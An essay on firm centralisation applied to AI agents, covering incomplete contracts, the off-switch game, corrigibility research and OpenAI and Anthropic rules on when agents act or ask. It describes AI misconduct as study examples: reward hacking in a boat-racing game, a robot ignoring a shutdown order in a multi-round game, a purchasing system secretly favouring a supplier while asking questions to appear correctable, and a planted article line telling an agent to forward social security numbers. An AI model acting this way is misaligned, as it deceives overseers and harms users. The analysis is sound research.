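Alonso and colleagues describe a similar case at the oil company BP in the 1990s. Its exploration arm split into almost fifty business units, whose heads at first looked after only their own results. BP then created groups where the heads could share ideas, and began to consider help given to other units when deciding promotions. Both companies were successful, and the economists chose them because they fit the argument. They said in 2008 that they knew of no statistical study that had tested the model's predictions.

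The result also depends on the two divisions being alike and deciding at the same time. If one division chooses first and the other follows, the leader decides more in his own interest, and the follower has a stronger reason to mislead him. Head office then does better whenever mismatch matters enough, even if the managers are only slightly biased. For any fixed δ, though, separate decisions still do better if the bias is small enough.

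### Knowing a little about everything

Seven years later, the same three economists took a more favourable view of head office in *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015). Their model starts with managers who have no conflict of interest and differ only in what they know. Each division manager has depth, knowing his own market better than anyone else does. The head of the company has breadth, knowing less about each market than its own manager but more than the other manager does.

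Suppose two divisions each decide how much to produce, and extra output in one raises the other's costs, for instance by keeping a shared personnel department busy. If demand rises in the first division's market, that division should produce more, which its manager can work out alone. The second should produce less because its costs have gone up, and that lets the first expand further.

How much these further changes matter depends on t, a measure between −1 and 1 of how strongly the divisions' decisions affect each other. Suppose the first division would produce 100 more units if the second didn't respond. If t is 0.5, the best joint response is for the first to add 133 units and the second to cut 67. If t is 0.8, the first should add 278 and the second should cut 222. Alonso and colleagues call the 100 units autonomous adaptation and the remaining changes coordinated adaptation, even when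 nobody directs them.

For the 100 units, it is enough that one manager knows his own market well. For the rest, each division has to know what is happening in the other's market. The head of the company may therefore do better than the specialists once the decisions are closely enough connected. She does so when

t²/(1 − t²) > (V − Vd)/(Vb − V)

where V is the error variance in what she knows about each market, Vd is the error variance in what a manager knows about his own, and Vb is the error variance in what he knows about the other's. If each manager knows his own market perfectly and the other's not at all, the head wins whenever V is below t². This is the same as the threshold in the washing-machine illustration, with δ/(1 + δ) in place of t. The condition applies when she is closer to the manager's own knowledge of his market than to the outsider's ignorance of it. If she isn't, a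 company that wants one person to make both decisions should choose one of the division managers, who at least knows one market well. In the illustration, this is true of a coordinator whose V is above 0.5.

In the model, broad knowledge becomes more valuable as competition increases. When customers are more sensitive to price, a change in one division's costs has a larger effect on how much it should sell, so decisions become more closely connected. This contradicts the common advice that competitive firms should decentralise because they need to respond to customers. Alonso and colleagues cite Unilever, which gave its operating companies wide freedom for decades but began to centralise after 1999. Its chief executive said in 2007 that a company with a hundred separate strategies risked having no strategy at all.

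However, several studies have found that firms facing more competition leave more decisions to their factory managers. Alonso and colleagues answer that a factory manager isn't a division head, and that a firm under pressure to cut costs may shift power from its marketing people to the factory. This is plausible, but it means those studies can't confirm the model either.

The most doubtful assumption is that division managers can't easily learn what the head of the company knows. If she sent both managers the weekly figures she uses, each would know the other's market as well as she does and his own better, so separate decisions would be best. She would keep her advantage if the managers were too busy to read the figures, or if she had learned things from each manager that the other would not hear.

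### Why the two models disagree

One version of the 2015 model, like the 2008 model, has slightly biased managers who choose what to reveal. In that version, a central decision-maker still does better when each division's output lowers the other's costs by enough, whereas in the 2008 model separate decisions do better whenever the bias is slight. The difference comes from what managers have to gain by misleading head office.

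In the 2008 paper, the German and Japanese drums need to match. The German manager wants head office to move his drum further towards what German buyers want, and to move the Japanese drum with it. Exaggerating German buyers' preferences helps him get both.

Suppose two divisions of a firm buy the same motor, which gets cheaper as they order more. A manager who overstates his demand can get the other division to produce more, which lowers his costs. But head office also wants his division to produce more than he would like, because it counts the other division's savings in full. Overstating his demand would make that worse, so he also has a reason to understate it. These incentives partly cancel out, and head office gets fairly honest reports. When the managers talk to each other directly, they only have a reason to overstate, so they learn less than head office would.

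When the managers can talk to each other, a coordinator does better only if her error variance is sufficiently smaller than their error variance about each other. In the illustration, it must be below 25 percent of theirs when δ is 1 and below 64 percent when δ is 4. For slightly biased managers, the 2008 formulas put it at 37.5 percent and 72 percent respectively, so she is better informed than they are, but not by enough. The same is true at every other value of δ. In the 2015 model, her lead is large enough once the divisions' outputs strongly complement each other.

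A company therefore can't choose between central and divisional control just by asking how important coordination is. It also has to ask what its divisions would gain from misleading each other, which few companies could estimate precisely. If the divisions share an interest in growing, a head office that hears from all of them may decide well. If they are arguing over a common standard, they will exaggerate to head office, and it may be better to let them settle it themselves, provided they care enough about the whole company.

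### Decentralised firms in the Great Recession

A recession can strengthen the case for both central and local control. Head office may need to close factories that their managers would fight to keep open. But customers and products also change quickly, and a factory manager may notice these changes before head office does. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) built on Aghion and Tirole's model of authority and tested which effect was stronger after 2008.

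Businesspeople have long argued about whether to centralise control. During the slump of 1920–21, one senior manager at Du Pont wanted to appoint a "dictator" with complete power to deal with the crisis, while another wanted to give each line of business control of its own affairs. Du Pont adopted the second proposal in September 1921. In June 2009 the Economist Intelligence Unit advised companies to decentralise, and that December it advised them to centralise.

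Aghion and colleagues used two surveys of manufacturers. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized firms in ten countries and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on new products, marketing and hiring. The interviewers scored the answers without telling the managers and without knowing how well the firms were doing. The researchers could match 1,330 of these firms to sales figures. The other survey, from the US Census Bureau, covered about 8,800 plants whose headquarters were elsewhere.

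The study measured how hard the recession hit by comparing exports in 2008–09 with exports in 2006–07 for each industry in each country and, for the American plants, for the particular products each plant made. It then compared firms that had given their plant managers more power than average before the crisis with firms that had given them less.

- Where exports had fallen, sales shrank by about 8.2 percent a year at decentralised firms and 11.8 percent a year at centralised ones. At those rates, a firm with sales of 100 million dollars would be down to about 77 million after three years if it was decentralised and 69 million if it was centralised.
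- Where exports had not fallen, the difference was 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.
- Among American plants, the gap between decentralised and centralised plants was about 3.5 percentage points wider in the badly hit group than in the other group.

Decentralised firms did not grow faster than other firms before the crisis, which suggests they were not simply better firms. The gap in growth appeared in 2008 and closed after about five years. The researchers also found the same result when they compared plants that belonged to the same firm but had different amounts of freedom, which rules out anything the whole firm had in common. Something else about decentralised firms may still have helped them only in a severe downturn.

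Another weakness of the American survey is that the Census Bureau sent it out in 2010 and asked managers to describe their plants as they had been in 2005. Managers had to remember who made the decisions before the crisis while knowing how it had turned out. The ten-country survey does not have this problem, and the two surveys' results are reassuringly similar.

The researchers also investigated why decentralisation helped. They measured how fast markets were changing by counting the products that American plants added and dropped. Decentralisation protected plants in industries where the recession was bad and this turnover also increased. In the terms of the illustration, head office's V had risen because its knowledge of each market went out of date faster. Explanations based on fear of bankruptcy or easier coordination fitted the data less well.

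Aghion and colleagues had made a larger claim in a 2017 working paper, that differences in how firms were organised accounted for about 15 percent of the differences between countries in economic growth after the crisis. The abstract of the later manuscript omits this claim, which seems wise, since countries also differ in many other ways, such as in their banks and government budgets. Aghion and colleagues expect that firms in calmer conditions often do better with central control.

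Cette, Lopez and colleagues (2024) used data from the same international survey to study how 18 industries in ten countries recovered between 2007 and 2015. They looked at management quality rather than who made the decisions, so their study doesn't test whether decentralisation helped.

The recession study is about power given to factory managers, as are the studies of competition that Alonso and colleagues set aside, so it doesn't settle the argument over division heads either. The recession also left many plants with separate problems, so one factory could drop a product that had stopped selling without waiting for another to change anything. When storms hit an airport, by contrast, flights compete for the same landing slots, which may be why owning the regional airline helped there.

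## An AI system's instructions as an incomplete contract

Like a factory manager in a recession, an AI system at work has instructions that were written before the trouble began. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points, assuming that a boat with a high score would also finish the race. The program learned to circle targets that earned points, and it never finished.

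Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat failures like this as routine. They argue that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, has gaps for most of the same reasons as a contract. Designers can't think of every circumstance, and covering the ones they do think of takes time and money. Just as courts can't enforce a term that depends on facts nobody can verify, there are goals that no known training method can teach. Companies sometimes leave a term open because they expect to know more later, and designers similarly release systems knowing they will revise the rewards.

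The parallel is weakest for bargaining. People may leave a contract vague to hide what they know from the other side, but designers don't negotiate with a program over its rewards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this but still conclude that designers should look for the best incomplete objective, as economists look for the best incomplete contract, instead of treating every faulty objective as an engineering accident.

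### The boxes and the vase

Their main example comes from a 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. When its owner puts it to work, a vase of water stands in its path. The robot ignores the vase because its reward depends only on boxes.

A person with the same contract, which pays her by the box and doesn't mention vases, would walk around a vase in her way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by the terms that law and custom add to any agreement. She expects that if she broke the vase, she would have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Her employer relies on those expectations and can hire her without listing everything in the room.

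Some gaps are harder to fill. Meeting a deadline might require breaking the vase. The boxes might hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, and the patients might believe that breaking this vase would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want AI systems to be able to predict which actions the people around them would condemn, and to weigh that condemnation against taking them. This differs from learning one person's preferences, since the machine's owner may not care about a vase while the neighbour who lent it does.

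Language models have made some progress on this because they learn from text in which people constantly argue about right and wrong. A robot running on one would probably walk around the vase. But a sensible person who saw both the vase and the deadline might ring her employer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention courts and lawyers for cases she can't resolve alone, but they don't work out when an AI system should settle a question itself and when it should wait for direction. They cite Williamson on incomplete contracts but never apply his distinction between autonomous and coordinated adaptation.

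### Matching the terms

Other writers have applied transaction cost economics to AI, mostly to identify new kinds of cost. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) shifts the emphasis from bargaining and opportunism to the cost of passing a task's context from one AI agent to another. This cost includes delay, details lost in summaries, and checking. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) adds a "human-override burden" as another cost. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, treats a written specification as the contract that governs an AI code generator, and claims to be the first to apply the theory in this way.

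The following comparison between Williamson's terms and an AI system's choices does not come from a published source. Suppose a company asks an AI coding system to speed up a slow sales report, but the instructions don't specify how.

| In the economics | For an AI system | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | A situation that the instructions don't cover | The report is slow because of how the company stores its data |
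| Autonomous adaptation | Filling the gap within the task | The system rewrites the report's own code |
| Dependency | Effects on other people's work or on shared resources | The billing program reads the same data |
| Coordinated adaptation | Escalation, after which a person directs the change | The system asks before it changes the shared data |

The system can rewrite the report's code and test the result without affecting anyone else, and having a person approve each line would add little. If it renames a column in the shared data, however, the billing program stops working until somebody updates it. The system may not know who maintains the billing program, and it can't tell them what to do. Somebody with authority over both sides has to schedule the changes together. So the rule for screws and doors seems to carry over. An AI system should fill gaps that affect only its own task and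 escalate when other people's work would have to change as well.

### Where the match strains

An AI system that fills a gap in its instructions is autonomous only in the sense that it works unsupervised, like the software agent that orders tin overnight, because it has no stake in the outcome. In economic terms, it is closer to an employee using her discretion.

Dependency also means something different here. The stamping firm could ask for 900,000 dollars because its customer couldn't easily replace it. A company can often switch from one AI system to another, and the system does not bargain for a share of the gain. The need to coordinate one decision with another, δ, still applies. The models of head offices and divisions, which leave out haggling, are therefore a better guide than the model of the buyer and its supplier.

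Many escalations also involve no joint adjustment. When a system asks whether it may delete a file, the person says yes or no and nobody else has to do anything. The reason to ask her is that she knows whether she needs the file, or that the decision is hers. Calling this coordinated adaptation stretches the term, and a system may have good reason to ask even when δ is zero.

The largest difference is that an AI system faces no price that reflects the burden its actions put on other people. If the new report takes up half of a shared computer's capacity, the billing team waits longer, but nobody charges the system. The company could charge for capacity, but somebody would have to set the charge. That person would face the difficulty Hayek saw in central planning, because the value of an hour on that computer depends on who else needs it that day.

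Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a remedy that economists call selling the firm to the agent, which makes the agent bear all the consequences of its actions. For a system that tags photographs on a social network, this would mean rewarding it for the size of the network, advertising revenue and good publicity, as well as for accurate tags. They think Google was probably hurt on all such measures when its software tagged Black people as gorillas. The idea is sound in principle, but a system could learn very little about any one of a billion tags from a year's advertising revenue.

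Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system estimate what the affected people would agree to. The system could apply a stored rule, simulate a negotiation or consult the people themselves. It should choose the method with the best expected result after subtracting the resources the method uses, including the effort of getting information from others. One way they score an agreement is to multiply together what each party gains from it.

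Suppose that, compared with no agreement, running the report now is worth 8 to the sales team and 1 to the billing team, and running it overnight is worth 5 to sales and 3 to billing. Running it now has the larger total, 9 against 8, but running it overnight has the larger product, 15 against 8, because it doesn't leave the billing team with almost nothing. A simulated negotiation like this can substitute for a price only if the system guesses well how much each option is worth to each team. A system that guesses badly makes the same kind of mistake as a head office that misjudges its divisions' markets.

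### What is left of the four promises

Under selective intervention, an owner overrules a unit only when that brings a net gain. This failed inside firms because it depended on four promises that people had reason to break, and all four change when the subordinate is an AI.

The owner's promise to let the unit keep its net receipts does not matter for an AI system, because the system earns nothing that head office could take by adjusting the accounts.

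The manager's promise to look after the owner's assets still matters for AI systems. If a company scores a coding system only on finished tasks, the system may leave behind code that nobody can maintain, just as the press shop manager skipped the overhaul. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to a problem Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied, in which a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less of other kinds of teaching, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, designers who want a self-driving car to be considerate to other drivers, which is harder to measure than speed, may have to reward it less for speed.

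The owner's promise to intervene only for a net gain mattered because managers who expected interference stopped trying. Today's AI systems show little sign of working less hard after a person overrules them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the problem could return with systems that plan strategically, because Aghion and Tirole showed that a subordinate searches less for information when his boss is well informed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether people could have information about a robot's performance that the robot ignores. For now, the owner's difficulty is knowing when an intervention would help.

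Head office's promise to report gains truthfully mattered because head office knew more than the press shop about what a change was worth. With an AI system, the subordinate's honesty is the concern, because the person often relies on the system's own account of what it did.

Selective intervention therefore looks more workable with an AI system than with a press shop, provided that people get honest reports and can stop the system. The law and ownership of the presses gave the firm's owner that power over the shop, but people's power to stop an AI system depends on engineering.

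### Whether to act or ask

The following example, also not from a published source, shows what the choice depends on. A company uses an AI system to buy parts, and the system finds a discount that ends tonight. There is a 70% chance that the company will keep using the part, in which case ordering now gains it $10,000. Otherwise, the engineers are about to change the design, and ordering now loses the company $20,000 because the parts become scrap. The instructions don't mention discounts. The system can place the order, do nothing, or ask the production manager, who knows about the design.

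If the system places the order, the company gains 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 20,000 = 1,000 dollars on average. If it asks a manager who is always right, the company gains 10,000 when the order is good and loses nothing when it isn't, which averages 7,000. A manager who is right 80% of the time approves 80% of the good orders and 20% of the bad ones, so asking is worth 5,600 − 1,200 = 4,400. The company must also subtract the cost of asking, which includes the manager's time and the chance that the discount ends before she answers.

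Now suppose the supplier accepts returns for a fee of 2,000 dollars, so a bad order costs only the fee.

| | No returns | Returns for a $2,000 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Order without asking | $1,000 | $6,400 |
| Ask a manager who is always right | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Ask a manager who is right 80% of the time | $4,400 | $5,480 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |

*Values for asking are before the cost of asking.*

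When the company can't return the parts, the system should ask the perfect manager if asking costs less than 6,000 dollars, and the other manager if it costs less than 3,400. When the company can return them, asking the perfect manager is worth at most 600 dollars. Asking the other manager makes things worse even if it is free, because she stops a fifth of the good orders and the bad ones are cheap to undo.

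This depends on the company noticing bad orders before the return deadline. If it notices only half of them by then, ordering without asking is worth 3,700 dollars instead of 6,400.

The manager's accuracy matters, just as the coordinator's error did when she directed two divisions. If orders can't be returned, asking the manager beats ordering without asking only if she is right more than about 54% of the time. But her average accuracy can mislead. A manager who approves everything without reading it is right 70% of the time, yet asking her is worth no more than not asking. Asking a manager who was right about 70% of good orders and 70% of bad ones would be worth 3,100.

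### The reviewer's attention

AI systems can produce questions much faster than a manager can answer them. Farrag cites data on more than 10,000 software developers in which a 98 percent rise in merged pull requests, the batches of code that teams accept into their software, coincided with a 91 percent rise in review time, while measures of what the organisations delivered stayed flat. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that checking has become the bottleneck.

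Suppose the production manager is always right but can answer only ten questions a day. The system finds fifty discounts a day, ten of them on parts that the company can't return. If it asks only about those ten, her answers are worth 10 × 6,000 = 60,000 dollars a day. If it asks about all fifty and she answers ten at random, on average two of her answers will be about parts that can't be returned and eight about parts that can, where an answer is worth only 600 dollars. Her answers are then worth 12,000 + 4,800 = 16,800 dollars a day. Asking about everything is less cautious than it sounds, because on average she doesn't get to eight of the ten irreversible orders.

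Questions have no price, so an AI system is not charged for the time each one uses, even though another question may need that time more.

### The off-switch game

The purchasing example is a version of the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows what the action is worth to her, either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is uncertain what that is.

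If the person overseeing the robot never makes mistakes, she allows only good actions and stops only harmful ones, so waiting for her decision can't be worse than acting. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working. The value of waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit and the expected harm. In the purchasing example these are 7,000 and 6,000 dollars, so asking the perfect manager is worth 6,000 dollars more than ordering straight away.

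The robot has no reason to ask a person whether it should act if it is certain what the action is worth, because it learns nothing from her answer. If it is certain and she sometimes makes mistakes, it does better not to ask. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

Making a system as uncertain as possible for the sake of safety can make it less useful. In the example of the manager who is right 80% of the time, when asking is free and orders can't be returned, a system that puts the chance of a good order at 95% instead of 70% will order without asking, and the company will gain 1,000 dollars on average instead of 4,400. A system that puts it at 30% will expect even an approved order to lose money, so it will do nothing and the company will gain nothing. Hadfield-Menell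 and colleagues found in their model that value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced value more when the robot had more options.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and its result gives the 4,400 for the fallible manager. (In one place, the printed theorem has the chance that she is right where it should have the chance that she is wrong. The proof is correct.) In the original model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A manager like this who approved 80% of the good orders would approve only about 6% of the bad ones, because a bad order loses twice as much as a good one gains, and asking her would be worth about 5,200. Whether real reviewers behave this way is an empirical question, and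 someone who approves requests out of habit may miss large harms as easily as small ones.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, objected that Wängberg and colleagues describe a mistaken person as someone who tries to harm herself. This is an odd description, though it doesn't affect the calculations when she has only two options. In their own model, the person first reveals her tastes, for example by choosing between risottos with more or less butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much she would like a new recipe, then decides whether to make it, do nothing or leave the decision to her. They confirmed that the robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about her wishes.

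These models contain one person and one proposed action, so, like Simon's model of the employer and the worker, they have no separate decisions to coordinate. They explain why a system should ask a person who knows her own wishes, but they don't cover the renamed column, where the system needs someone to direct the billing team.

### When the assumptions fail

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxed three assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the person is rational and that answering the robot has no downside for her. ("Corrigibility" is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or turn it off, and CIRL is the framework behind the game.) Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can take an action worth −1 or another worth 1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut down, it should ignore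 her, because it can use the remaining rounds to propose the other action. Freedman and Gleave fixed this by letting her answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut down", so that an order to shut down means she wants nothing further.

The burden of answering questions is harder to reduce. People judge small steps more accurately than long plans, which is a reason for a system to ask often. But Freedman and Gleave point out that a household robot would be useless if it asked before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate. The best robot therefore sometimes acts without asking, as the purchasing system does when it can return the parts. Freedman and Gleave conclude that designers should think of corrigibility as a matter of degree.

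A further assumption is that the person knows everything the system knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in an example about deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI system has a program that works on only one of these versions, and only the system knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the program in each.

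| | Program made for 1.0 | Program made for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the system always asks and she can answer only yes or no, her best policy is to say yes if she has version 2.0 and no if she has version 1.0. The average value is (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. It is better for the system to run the 1.0 program without asking, because the worst result is small, and to ask only about the 2.0 program, which could crash her computer. The average value is then (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, so even a perfectly rational user gains if the system sometimes acts without asking.

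The question is also at fault, so asking less often isn't the only remedy. If the system told her which program it had, she could choose correctly every time, and the average would be (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has seen, the other can make the decision alone. A bare request for approval is therefore worth much less than one that includes the facts. But they also found cases in which the best system defers less often when the person is better informed or when the two can exchange limited messages.

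Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that uncertainty will make a system defer at all. The system might not value learning, or it might value learning but be unsure that it will learn what people prefer. The person's answer is then less useful to it than the model assumes.

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, also pointed out that uncertainty about people's wishes gives a system a reason to defer only until it has learned everything it can about them. They call this problem fully updated deference, and it can do harm if the system is confident but wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would have a reason to ask people which colour they prefer,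 but not whether they want paperclips.

Gleave gives a more everyday version in a comment on the post about corrigibility. If a system is confident that someone loves vanilla ice cream and she asks for chocolate, it might conclude that she is reluctant to admit her plain tastes.

All of these objections apply to the purchasing example, because the system itself estimated the 70%. If a system is wrong about the odds, it will also be wrong about when to ask. This is a reason for developers to require that some cases, such as orders the company can't return, go to a person whatever the system estimates.

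### Asking as a signal

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask might show whether its aims match people's. They borrow the idea from Michael Spence, who argued that employers can learn about a graduate's ability from a degree even if the course teaches nothing useful, provided that studying is harder for less able people. Similarly, a badly aligned system loses more when a person intervenes, because the intervention replaces the action it prefers with another. A system that readily accepts intervention may therefore be better aligned.

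Counting a system's questions wouldn't show how open it is to correction, because it could ask only about matters on which it already agrees with people. For example, a purchasing system might handle 100 orders, use 5 of them to favour a particular supplier at the company's expense, and ask about the other 95. An honest, well-informed system might ask about only 10. Judged by the number of questions, the dishonest system looks far more open to correction. The off-switch game raises a similar doubt. In that game a system asks because it is uncertain, so a well-aligned system that knows its user's wishes has little reason to ask.

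Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a more complex design might work if it took account of what the questions were about. The company would also have to look at the orders that neither system mentioned. In this example, a manager who checked one of the five orders the dishonest system did not mention would find the favoured supplier.

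## When AI systems act, ask or stop: developers' rules and measured behaviour

A purchasing system that finds a discount can rarely calculate whether to order or ask, because it would need good estimates of the odds and of the manager's accuracy. Developers therefore give their models general rules. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. People who use AI agents, systems that can take actions such as editing files or sending email, set further limits in the product.

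These rules have gaps too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares them to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to settle unclear ones. OpenAI doubts that an instruction to be "helpful and safe" would be enough even for a very intelligent model, because people disagree about what that means and intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make.

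### The scope an agent agrees with its user

OpenAI ranks instructions by source. Its root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Instructions from OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by those from companies that build applications on its models, and then those from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and a model may set them aside when the context suggests that the user wants something else.

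In September 2025 OpenAI added two principles for agents. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain the main one by comparing the agent to a consultant, who may do only what the client has agreed to in a scope of work. Under the version of the Spec dated 27 October 2025, the agent and the user should share an understanding of which smaller goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money and data it may use, and when it must stop for approval (OpenAI, 2025).

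In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the agent to book everything through a saved travel account. The agent replies with one list that covers non-stop flights, three nights in a hotel, local transport, a budget of 4,000 dollars and a deadline of 24 hours. Once the user approves the list, the agent can book the trip without asking about each part.

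The approved list resembles the range of tasks in Simon's employment contract, from which the employer chose. Here the agent chooses, so the user has to trust it to pick a suitable hotel as well as to follow instructions.

OpenAI allowed no exceptions to the scope, even for an action that seemed to be in the user's interest. If the only suitable flights brought the trip to 4,100 dollars, the agent would have to ask before spending the extra 100. If agents could exceed a budget whenever they thought it worthwhile, users would have to guess how far each agent would go. OpenAI also required every scope to have a time limit, and banned hacking, deception and the creation of further agents unless the agent's instructions explicitly authorised them.

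OpenAI wanted AI systems to ask few questions within the scope. It warned that users who had to confirm trivial actions might get into the habit of confirming everything.

An agent can often avoid having to ask the user a question by choosing an action that is easier to undo. When asked to delete six months of promotional email, OpenAI's model agent offers to archive the messages so that the user can recover them. It can also make a backup or try a change on a copy first. Archiving makes the email request reversible, as the supplier's returns policy did for the discounted parts.

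How a model should handle doubt about what the user wants depends on what is at stake. For a simple request, it should make a safe guess and state its assumptions. In agent work, it should minimise the irreversible losses that a misunderstanding could cause. It should ask before a consequential step if the instruction doesn't fit the user's apparent aim, seems to contain a slip such as a missing "not", or may have come from somebody else. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary to email to colleagues. The last line of the article tells the agent to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The agent writes the summary and asks about the last line, so the user doesn't have to wait for the summary.

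### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI replaced that text on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the rules around the values of faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

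The new version adds guidance on using what a model already knows about a person. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone who once mentioned wanting predictable hours and now asks for help comparing job offers. The model can take that preference into account as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. This lies between acting and asking, because the model goes ahead and the person has to step in only if the assumption is wrong. It suits a comparison of job offers better than a hotel booking, where a traveller may lose her deposit before she notices the mistake.

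Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He regretted that the rule on controlling side effects had moved from root level to user level, so that a user can now explicitly override it. He also reported an assessment from Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that the change made no practical difference given what users could already permit. That is plausible when the user knows what she is allowing, but side effects fall partly on other people, and she may be waiving their protection too. Root rules against serious harm still apply, and OpenAI kept at root level a requirement to treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test.

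Two additional rules close gaps an agent might exploit. One bars it from bypassing a restriction indirectly or by delegating the forbidden step. The other requires it to support human oversight, including attempts to correct it or shut it down, and to report evidence that the oversight has failed.

OpenAI also addressed models deciding what a user "really" wants. If a user asks for help sending an angry email that she will probably regret, the model can raise that possibility and help her think it over. But it shouldn't treat its prediction that she will change her mind as a decision she has already made, as happens in Gleave's ice cream example.

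Mowshowitz's main complaint was that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so they teach little about difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in rules for unforeseen situations. An agent needs help when a deadline favours one action and the risk of a mistake favours another, but it rarely needs help to see that it shouldn't email social security numbers to a stranger.

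### How Anthropic's rules differ

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but for most situations Anthropic explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October revision widened the difference.

The two companies mostly agree on scope. Anthropic wants Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. For example, if Claude is fixing one bug and notices another, it should point out the second but need not fix it. Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked. Following the last condition depends on how well Claude can predict their answer.

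Anthropic is more explicit about the drawbacks of waiting than OpenAI was in 2025. It accepts that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and tells Claude to look for ways around this, such as asking a question while continuing with other work, or making a choice that is clear and easy to reverse. It adds that a pause is usually most likely to be worth the delay when it comes just before a destructive action.

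| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The action can't be undone | Look for a reversible route, and make backups | Pause for confirmation just before a destructive step |
| It affects other people | Disrupt them as little as possible, and don't contact them uninvited | Weigh how severe and widespread the harm is, and whether they consented |
| The user's intent is unclear | Guess safely and state the assumption, but ask before a costly step | Look for the most plausible reading, and ask if real ambiguity remains |
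| Waiting is costly | Agree on the trade-offs beforehand | Ask while continuing with other work |
| The action is outside the scope | Ask for a wider scope, without exceptions | Raise the matter or decline |

Neither company gives much guidance on finding the right person to ask. For example, the agent working on the slow sales report might ask the sales manager whether it may rename the shared column. She might say yes because she doesn't know or doesn't care that the billing program reads it. The agent would then have followed the rules about asking, even though she has no authority over billing.

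### Whether models follow the rules

Both companies' documents describe how they intend their models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the October revision. This gap is partly deliberate, since OpenAI usually writes its rules up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour.

*SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to measure how far the answers of 16 models depart from the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It concentrated on cases where the rules, the tested model and the model grading its answers all came from the same developer, so a failure could not come from a rival's different idea of good behaviour. It found significant and consistent discrepancies between the answers and the rules. The method can miss failures, because a grader and a tested model with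 similar training may misread a rule in the same way. The study also graded only answers to prompts, and a model that answers well may still behave differently after several hours of work on somebody's files.

One of OpenAI's explanations for such gaps is that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. This is particularly relevant to unforeseen situations. For example, a model might learn to ask for approval whenever a command contains the word "delete". It would do well on tests about deletion, but at work it would ask before deleting a temporary file that nobody needs and overwrite the only copy of a contract without asking, because that command is "save".

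### Permission settings

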